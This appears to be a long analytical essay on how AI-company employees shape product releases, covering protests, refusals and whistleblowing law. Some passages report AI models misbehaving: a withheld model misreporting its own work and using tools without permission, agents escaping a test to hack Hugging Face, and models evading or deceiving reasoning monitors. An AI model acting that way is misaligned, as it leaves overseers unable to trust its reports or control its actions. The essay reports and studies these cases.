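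The best-known internal opponent of adult mode was a senior executive, Ryan Beiermeister. She was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and her team wrote the rules for how people could use the company's products. She told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. OpenAI fired her in January 2026, after a leave of absence, alleging sex discrimination against a male employee. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that she called the allegation "absolutely false" and that OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public evidence is not enough to settle the dispute.

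OpenAI shelved the feature about two months after Beiermeister's dismissal. The timing of her dismissal could have frightened junior colleagues whatever the real reason for it, but the objections evidently continued.

OpenAI had several other reasons to stop. Its system for estimating users' ages misidentified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at 100 million a week, so the system could have let in up to 12 million of them. The company also had trouble training models that had previously avoided erotic content, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Investors wondered why it would risk its reputation for a product with limited business upside, according to *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO*. OpenAI was also dropping side projects to focus on its main products, and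 announced in the same week that it would close its video generator, Sora.

heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that investors' criticism and internal resistance were together decisive. That leaves open how much the staff added. Suppose investors' doubts had a 50% chance of stopping the feature, the technical problems 50% and the staff's objections 40%, each independently of the others. Without the staff, the chance of stopping it would have been 75% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5). With them it would have been 85% (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6). The staff would have added only ten percentage points, although they had a 40% chance of succeeding alone.

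These numbers are invented, and the real reasons were not independent. Newspapers had reported the internal opposition before March, and investors may have worried partly because of those reports. If so, some of the influence attributed to the investors came from the staff.

The delays are better evidence that the staff mattered. Business Today (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed the launch amid internal debate over whether to scrap the feature. If nobody had objected, OpenAI might have launched it in December or soon afterwards, although the faulty age checks might also have delayed it. By March the company would then have had to decide whether to take the feature away from paying customers, which is harder than not launching it. The debate may have delayed the launch long enough for OpenAI to drop the feature for commercial reasons.

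Adult mode was still on hold in September 2026, with no launch date, and ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI said in March that it wanted to wait for long-term research. It has not committed to dropping the idea, so it could revive adult mode if age checks improve and a study is reassuring.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

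The strongest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI withheld in September 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, days or weeks before the planned launch. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

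GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so weak performance in the ordinary sense can't explain the decision. But its safety faults were also commercial faults, because a business that lets an AI agent handle its files does not want a false report of what the agent did with them.

OpenAI also had reason to fear another public incident. Its agents had escaped from a test that summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Seetharaman reported in September 2026 that the company then paused much of its model development for two weeks. Even an executive who cared only about the company's reputation might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra after that.

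Still, the researchers' findings were probably necessary for the decision, because executives could not have acted on faults they did not know about. It is unclear whether anyone had to argue for it against opposition, since Jain is a senior manager who was speaking for the company, and OpenAI has not published the researchers' messages or the minutes of any meeting. If Jain's team reported two failed tests and the leadership agreed at once, the case shows that testing works but provides little evidence about dissent.

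The September 2026 case is still encouraging for testers when compared with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In 2025, testers sensed that something was off, but the measurements looked good. In September 2026, the researchers could point to a decline from one model to the next.

Two other delays at OpenAI began with formal evaluations or senior staff. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its own tests, and also paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, Axios reported. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI promised from the start to release the model eventually. In 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. Aidan Clark, the vice president of research who oversaw that team, said it needed more time because "our bar for an open source model is high", according to Samaa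 TV. Clark was too senior to count as a mid-level practitioner. A company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so caution before launch matters more than it does for a chatbot that the company can roll back.

### How long a block lasts

Most of these products, or close relatives of them, reappeared:

| Product | Held back | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Meena and LaMDA | From 2020 | Character.AI's chatbots in 2022, and Bard in March 2023 |
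| Amazon's hiring tool | By early 2017 | A new team trying again by October 2018 |
| OpenAI's adult mode | From December 2025 | Still no launch date in September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | Release on 3 September, 27 days later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | Release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days later |

The two blocks on OpenAI's flagship models lasted weeks, while the block on adult mode, which investors considered a minor source of income, has lasted much longer. This is probably because OpenAI's business depends on having a leading model. Google held its chatbots back for about three years, and for most of that time its executives did not think the business depended on them. Five cases are too few to prove a pattern.

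Even a short delay can do a lot of good if the company uses it to repair the product. Suppose a faulty product would cause 10 units of harm a month for 24 months. A two-month delay with no repair prevents 20 units. If the company uses those two months to halve the monthly harm, it prevents 130, because the product causes 110 units over the remaining 22 months instead of 220. What the engineers do during a short delay therefore matters a good deal to the objector who won it.

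OpenAI used at least part of the time to work on GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. It said in *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful hacking by the model, which it had by then classed as having critical abilities.

The result for GPT-6.1 Astra is more mixed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's safety report on the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. On most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, the successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI undid much of the decline that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which resembles the dishonesty Jain described. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that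 similar scores may even mean OpenAI is losing ground, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with the last Astra model it had released, not the one it withheld, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem it fixed in those 50 days. OpenAI withheld only the larger model. It had put the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol on sale, and *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) lists its price.

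### The dispute over unreleased models

On 24 November 2026, a week after that launch, Axios reported a much wider disagreement. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than anything the companies sell, and in internal tests they have been difficult or impossible to control. Some sources said the most advanced ones hide their reasoning, or write a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

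The employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use, perhaps while selling narrower products based on them. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are, and researchers and other staff said they feared that executives would put profits first.

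An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said that its responsibility begins in training and that it may slow down or hold back even when doing so hurts its own interests. It also said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

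Anthropic is right that withholding a model from the public removes only some of the danger. According to Mills, unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face hack. Jain made a similar point about GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that development has to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Even if employees persuade a company to cancel a launch, it could therefore keep using the model for its own research, where fewer outsiders can see what goes wrong.

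It is too early to say whether this dissent worked. Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and "many" could mean a small minority or most of the research staff. People who are alarmed also have more reason to call a reporter than others do. The models' absence from the market is weak evidence that the dissent had an effect, since a company may hold a model back because it is expensive to run or still being tested.

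Some company leaders have voiced the same fears publicly. In September Anthropic's head of alignment, quoting an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that development was becoming too fast "for us to keep safe." If Anthropic permanently withholds a model, it will be hard to tell whether staff persuaded Amodei or he had already decided to withhold it.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* that neither company had announced a plan for these models when the Axios story appeared. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring this by how well a model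 predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure is easy to game. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested limits before the Axios story, so the staff's complaints to Mills cannot have been the source of the idea. An agreed limit could still give a worried researcher a written standard to cite against a release, if the companies can agree on what to measure.

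## Refusing the work: professional codes, opt-outs and collective protest

A researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can argue against its release and still keep building it. Refusing to work on it creates an immediate problem for the company, which has to find someone else to do the work. How serious the problem is depends on how easily the company can replace the researcher and whether anything stops it from punishing them for refusing.

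### Professional codes and licences

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code of ethics, which made no measurable difference in McNamara and colleagues' experiment, says members should report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and may need to blow the whistle if leaders do nothing. Members should check their facts first, since a careless report can also do harm. The duties are stricter for machine learning, where members should take "extraordinary" care over risks, according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess those risks frequently or not deploy the system.

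Members of IEEE, a society for electrical and electronics engineers, agree to put public safety first and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. In a code of conduct, IEEE (2014) added a promise not to retaliate against people who report violations.

A tester worried about companion mode could quote the ACM clause to her manager, since nobody can predict how attached users will be after a year. But the ACM's published complaint procedure applies only to members, and the manager may not be one. The heaviest penalty is expulsion, and software companies don't require membership, so an expelled engineer could keep the same job.

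Professional codes have more force in licensed professions. In the United States, a state board can revoke the licence of an engineer who certifies an unsafe bridge. If one engineer refuses to approve the plans, the client has to find another licensed engineer, who has the same duty and could also lose their licence. An AI company can replace a reluctant tester with anyone it likes, because testers don't need a licence.

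Even in engineering, many practitioners don't need a licence, because most US states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. The national licensing body introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Licences also work best where the profession agrees on a standard. Structural engineers broadly agree on how much load a beam should carry, but there is no agreed limit on how much a chatbot may encourage users to become attached to it.

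### Who has a right to refuse

Several other groups of workers have a legal right to refuse certain work:

| Who may refuse | On what grounds | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British health workers asked to take part in an abortion | Conscience, except when treatment is necessary to save life or prevent grave permanent injury | No legal duty to take part |
| US employees facing a hazard | Reasonable fear of death or serious injury, with no time for an inspection and no repair after asking the employer | The employer may not punish them |
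| British employees facing a hazard | Reasonable belief in serious and imminent danger to themselves or others | They can bring a claim over dismissal or other punishment |

The British rule on hazards is the closest to what an AI tester would need, because it covers danger to other people. In 1999 an appeal tribunal heard the case of a chef who had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, and ruled that the people in danger could be members of the public. An engineer who refuses to switch on untested hospital software might make a similar argument, but a tester who objects to companion mode probably could not, since emotional dependence takes months to develop and is hardly an imminent danger.

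Conscientious objection doesn't require the objector to prove danger, but British courts have kept it narrow. Two Glasgow midwives who ran a labour ward objected to delegating and supervising abortion work. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the right to object covered only hands-on participation. A similar rule at an AI company would let an engineer refuse to tune a model for drones, but not refuse to improve the general model that the drone team starts from.

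A few technology companies have offered employees something weaker than a right to refuse work. In October 2018, when some Microsoft employees opposed a bid for a Pentagon contract, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that staff who did not want to work on a project could look for another team, and that the company would support such moves. This option is most useful to people who have other projects to move to, like the senior engineer in Widder and colleagues' interviews.

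Fortune (2026) reports that staff at Google DeepMind in London are asking for an individual right to refuse to contribute to projects on moral grounds, along with an independent ethics body. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that management considers such matters outside collective bargaining, which it says covers only subjects such as holiday pay and hours. Management has a point about the law. A British union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can normally insist on bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays, though the two sides could agree to discuss more.

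### Google and Project Maven

The best-known collective refusal in AI began with Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage. Employees argued about the project internally in early 2018, and Gizmodo made it public in March. Roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following year.

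A week later Google published its AI principles, so employees won a written rule against weapons work as well as the end of one contract. Google removed the rule in February 2025, in an update that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, helped write.

A much smaller group also got results in 2018, when nine Google engineers refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature, and that October Google dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its AI principles and that parts of the contract went beyond its government certifications. The engineers' refusal may be part of why Google lacked those certifications, though Google was never the favourite for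 the contract. Google has since built an air-gapped cloud that governments can use for secret work.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers. Computer Weekly reports that the system has had a role in choosing targets in the Iran war. The protest changed what Google supplied and for how long, but it did not stop the military from getting the technology.

In March 2026, years after Google dropped Project Maven, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on the company because of that decision, according to a New York Times report that Turner (2026) quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

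### The Pentagon contracts of 2026

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent early 2026 trying to stop Google from accepting military terms that Anthropic had rejected. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government responded by designating it a supply-chain risk.

Turner did not expect mass petitions to work, because he thought Google had learned to withstand them. He guessed that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, would care more about losing a few people who were hard to replace, above all Jeff Dean, the chief scientist. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to act, then wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body for Dean to lead. Hassabis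 passed the proposal to senior policy staff, who Turner says never evaluated it.

Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which added to some Pentagon officials' doubts about Google. No public evidence shows that he threatened to resign over Google's own contract, so Turner's theory about Pichai remains untested. Dean left Google that summer, but Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure to the deal.

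Other employees wrote directly to Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work and telling him that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes" (Bloomberg, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work*, 2026). More than 600 people signed, including 20 directors and vice presidents who signed openly. Almost immediately afterwards, news broke that Google had signed the contract. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without human oversight, but that experts consider this language unenforceable. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the contract as obliging Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

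The letter eventually reached about a thousand signatures, and several people resigned. Turner was one of them. Another was a Google director who left in June, as Collins (2026) describes in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, stopped working in April by combining sick leave with holiday, and resigned in October. She had joined to work on routing electricity more efficiently, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). A right to decline military projects would not have solved her problem, because she objected to what her employer did with other people's work.

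Some employees turned to unions. In an internal vote among Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind, 98% favoured unionising (Middle East Eye, *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties*). Only people who had already joined a union were included, so the result is weak evidence of their colleagues' views. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*). A change in British law then gave unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). A formal vote covering about 1,200 DeepMind employees in London is due soon.

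Liguori published DeepMind's employment agreement, which barred researchers for life from disparaging the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend it, the one concession Liguori won. If it does, staff will be able to criticise later launches more freely.

### Protest, publicity and the customer

Staff dissent at OpenAI over a similar Pentagon contract had a better result. At least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Google's deal attracted less attention, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Both companies faced internal objections, but only OpenAI faced a large public backlash and promised changes. This suggests that publicity mattered, though OpenAI had also embarrassed itself by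 saying beforehand that it shared Anthropic's limits.

The timing of events at Microsoft allows a clearer comparison between employee protest and press reporting. Employees had protested for over a year against the company's work for the Israeli military. In May 2025 Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence that its technology had helped harm people in Gaza, and in August it fired four employees over protests on its premises. On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian news outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later Microsoft withdrew some storage and AI services from the unit but kept other contracts with the Israeli military.

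Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting and said its sources had information Microsoft could not get, because the company does not look at customers' data. Press exposure was probably the immediate cause of the decision, since it supplied evidence that a year of protest had not. But some of the newspaper's sources worked at Microsoft, so employees may have influenced the decision more by talking to reporters than by occupying an office. In the Maven case, the petition, the leaks and the news stories came too close together to separate their effects.

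These disputes are mainly about who the customer is, and only partly about whether the product is safe. The Maven protesters did not say that Google's image recognition was faulty, and better software would have made many of them more uncomfortable. The 2026 contracts also raise some safety questions. A DeepMind researcher pointed out to Nolan that nobody had trained or evaluated Google's general models specifically for surveillance or weapons, and Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to weaken its own filters on request.

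Large protests tend to be about a company's customers, for practical reasons. Anyone at Google can understand a Pentagon contract and form an opinion about it, but perhaps a dozen testers know that a chatbot has become clingier. A safety fault can also disappear with the next update, leaving protesters without a cause. The success of the Maven petition is therefore weak evidence that a petition could stop companion mode.

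An online archive called Collective Action in Tech records protests, strikes and letters by technology workers. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (2022), by William Boag and colleagues, characterises 150 documented actions, which concern pay, discrimination and working conditions as well as product ethics. The Maven protest was one of many, but these records depend on public reports, so they can't establish how typical such cases are or provide a reliable success rate.

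### Whether engineers have lost leverage

Former and current Google employees told the reporter Nolan that staff have less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan (not the reporter), an engineer who resigned over Maven, blamed layoffs and executives' hope that AI might replace engineers. She also said organising became harder after Maven because Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

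The numbers of signatures fit her account, at least at first sight. The shares below use the approximate size of the whole workforce of Google's parent company, Alphabet, at the time:

| Petition at Google | Signatures | Share of workforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 of 85,000 | 4.7% |
| Against classified military work, 2026 | About 1,000 of 190,000 | 0.5% |
| For job security, July 2026 | More than 4,500 of 190,000 | 2.4% |

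TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026) describes the job-security petition, which shows that thousands of Google employees can still organise despite the closed mailing lists, and that many of them are worried about losing their jobs. Such people may be willing to ask for better redundancy terms but not to challenge a military contract. However, the military letter circulated largely among AI staff, so the share of the whole workforce that signed it understates support among the people closest to the technology.

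The job market has become harder for ordinary programmers. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, and by early 2025 US job postings for software developers on Indeed were about a third below their pre-pandemic level. Google also became more willing to punish protest. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with Israel, and it fired more soon afterwards.

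Researchers who are hard to replace have more bargaining power. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that the company worries about losing staff and has had no layoffs in years. Some want a union now, before management can claim that AI could do their jobs. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Altman, and he was back within five days. The employees had unusual leverage because nearly everyone joined in and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

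An example with invented numbers shows how AI-written code could widen this difference. Suppose 1,000 engineers sign a letter, each has a 2% chance of resigning, and replacing one costs $500,000. The company's expected loss is then $10 million. If AI tools halve the cost of replacing an engineer, the expected loss falls to $5 million. For a chief scientist with a 10% chance of leaving, whose departure would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is still $100 million. On these numbers, Turner was right to spend his time on Dean. But dissent then depends on a few senior people, most of whom are not mid-level practitioners and have more reason to be loyal to the company.

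Employees' weaker bargaining position does not fully explain Google's firmness in 2026. Refusing the Pentagon had become riskier, as Anthropic's punishment showed, and several competitors had already accepted similar terms. Google might have signed even if its engineers had been as hard to replace as in 2018. The evidence that AI-written code in particular has reduced their leverage is still mostly the opinion of Google employees.

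### Whether staff should have this power

In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan identify several grounds on which workers claim a say over AI. Workers know the systems closely, they want some control over how their work is used, and some of them are subject to the systems themselves. Many protesters add that they share responsibility for the harm. A DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that "the things I've pushed to improve" might now help to hurt people.

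Engineers' close knowledge of a product is a strong reason to listen to them in disputes about its faults, but a weaker one in disputes about a customer. A Gemini engineer knows how often the model makes mistakes, but not what a classified military unit will do with it or what would happen if that unit had to manage without it. Turner replies that Google's leaders don't know either, since the government won't tell them how it uses the model. That is a good argument against signing an unrestricted contract, but it doesn't show that engineers understand defence.

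In 2019, Microsoft employees asked Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to cancel a contract to supply headsets to the US Army. He said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that people in democracies had elected to protect their freedoms. Neither the engineers nor Nadella were elected, and the thousand who signed at Google may not represent even their colleagues. But a company that declines to sell something leaves the government free to buy it elsewhere or pass a law. Nadella's objection is stronger if every capable company refuses, because engineers would then in effect be setting defence policy.

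Staff can also use their power against caution. The OpenAI employees who brought Altman back overruled a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit, and the builders of LaMDA left Google so that they could launch a chatbot. Engineers given a veto over deployment decisions would likely use it against delays as well as launches.

Another objection is that refusal hands the work to less careful people. Maven continued without Google, and after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted looser ones. To address this, more than 600 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter asking both companies to refuse together, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. OpenAI signed its own deal the same day, which shows how hard such an agreement is to keep. Still, a replacement may be slower or less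 able, and a company that expects to lose staff may offer fewer dangerous terms.

Some people conclude that worried employees should stay and influence decisions from inside. Turner answers that Hassabis was in a position to do this for every one of these contracts, and that the classified deal contained no binding concession. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot check. One argument for staying is that Dean's court brief worried Pentagon officials partly because he was still at Google.

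Many of the arguments against staff power apply to a veto rather than to an individual opt-out. An engineer who asks for other work still leaves the company to decide about the product, so it matters less whether she is right or whether anyone elected her. The company can limit the disruption by requiring notice and excluding emergencies, as the British abortion rule does. But if the company can easily replace her, the opt-out protects her conscience and not the users. To affect a release, she would also need to tell the decision-makers why she refused, and they would need a reason to care.

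## Whistleblowing channels and legal protection

An employee who wants decision-makers to know why she objects usually tells her manager first. If that fails, she can use a company hotline, and a serious report may reach the board. These are all forms of internal whistleblowing. Outside the company, she can approach a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. Each step gives her manager less control over the report but takes it further from anyone who can delay a launch. Outsiders have to learn how the product works before they can judge the complaint, and the product may be on sale by then.

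### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to disparage it. If he refused, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

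That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee on its board, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. The letter made four requests of AI companies, and the results so far are uneven:

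| Request in June 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No contracts that stop people criticising a company over risks | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped such terms, but Meta enforced one in 2025 |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic have anonymous internal channels, without the independent body |
| A culture of open criticism | In dispute, above all at OpenAI |
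| No retaliation against people who go public after other routes fail | Some protection in the European Union, very little in the United States |

The first request had the quickest effect. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones unless the clause was mutual, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the industry. Anthropic also removed these clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

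In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements could penalise workers for going to federal regulators and made them waive their right to a whistleblower's reward, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. The SEC has not announced any action. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to stop people from talking to regulators, and published its reporting policy a few months later.

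Other companies have kept such terms. In March 2025 Meta won an arbitration order that stopped Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting a memoir critical of the company. Meta argued that she had signed the agreement voluntarily, according to *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), part of an AI safety index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The lifelong ban that Sofia Liguori published was still in Google DeepMind's employment agreement this autumn.

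### What the companies promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026, is the most detailed public text from any of these companies. It covers everyone who works for OpenAI, including interns and contractors. A tester worried about companion mode could talk to her manager or the Compliance team, or use the Integrity Line, a hotline run by that team. She can stay anonymous on the hotline and still answer follow-up questions.

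OpenAI's next steps depend on whether it classes her report as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. For misconduct, meaning a breach of law or company policy, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and give an update within 30. Investigators collect documents and interview people. They sometimes check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

OpenAI reviews safety concerns but says the review is not a formal investigation. Compliance asks relevant experts whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It can then take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, or conclude that this is a business decision the appropriate people have already made. The tester will hear when the review ends, but OpenAI sets no deadline for it.

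If OpenAI's executives had read that companion mode was clingy and launched it anyway, Compliance could close the report and no one would have broken the policy. The tester might do better to point to a specific rule that the team had intentionally broken, since OpenAI counts that as misconduct and investigates it. Even then, a team could finish a two-week staged launch before the 30-day update was due.

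The other companies publish less:

| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymity | What outsiders can read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Managers, Compliance or the Integrity Line | Yes | The full policy |
| Anthropic | The officer responsible for its scaling policy | Yes | A policy on breaches of that scaling policy |
| Microsoft | The company's ordinary reporting channels | Yes | A short passage in its framework for advanced AI |
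| Meta | Not public for AI safety | Not public for AI safety | General rules on conduct and complaints |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Not public | No full policy |
| xAI | Not public | Not public | No full policy |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it promises as its models become more dangerous. When Anthropic published its rules for reporting breaches of this policy, AIWI pointed out that they did not cover other misconduct or illegal acts, which Anthropic handled under unpublished policies. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. A tester with doubts about companion mode would probably have to use the forum, because clinginess doesn't breach the scaling policy.

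The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an overall score of 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Google scored 10 for the range of people it protects and 2 for how easily they can find the policy. Some of the scores are out of date. OpenAI, for example, got 3 for the range of people it protects two months before it issued its current policy. According to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a Dutch comparison of more than 70 companies' reporting systems put Google in the bottom three, so the ranking evidently depends a good deal on what the assessor looks for.

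None of the companies that AIWI rates (Microsoft is not among them) publishes how many reports it received, what it did about them or how many whistleblowers later left. In the Dutch comparison, 54% of companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI companies could do the same without revealing anything about their models. Until they do, outsiders can compare the companies' promises but have no way to tell whether a hotline report has ever delayed a release.

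### The law in California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first US state law with whistleblower rules written for companies that build the most powerful models. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both thresholds, according to the Institute for Law & AI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others have probably joined it since, because models keep getting larger.

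SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if nobody has broken a law. They can tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The law protects other employees only when they report a legal violation, including a violation of SB 53.

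A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight.
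- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The institute points out some odd results. A danger to 49 people doesn't count, and neither does a cyberattack of any size that a person orders the model to carry out. The courts may have to decide whether an engineer whose colleagues work on security is in the first group. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to attack models in search of faults.

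The second group's rights are more useful than they look, because large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. An engineer in any role who had good reason to think that OpenAI had released a model in breach of its Frontier Governance Framework could therefore report it to the attorney general. The same applies if a company misleads the public about catastrophic risks or fails to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

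Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains. Through the quarterly summary, an employee's concern can reach directors without her manager passing it on, which is seldom possible otherwise. However, the company is free to try to identify her, and may succeed quickly if only a dozen people knew about the fault. She can use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but she can sue over retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause for that belief.

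The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat, because she can win damages, a court order and her legal fees. But a report may have no effect on the product. The attorney general has no clear mandate to act when no one has broken a law, and the state office that collects incident reports lacks clear power to make a company change anything.

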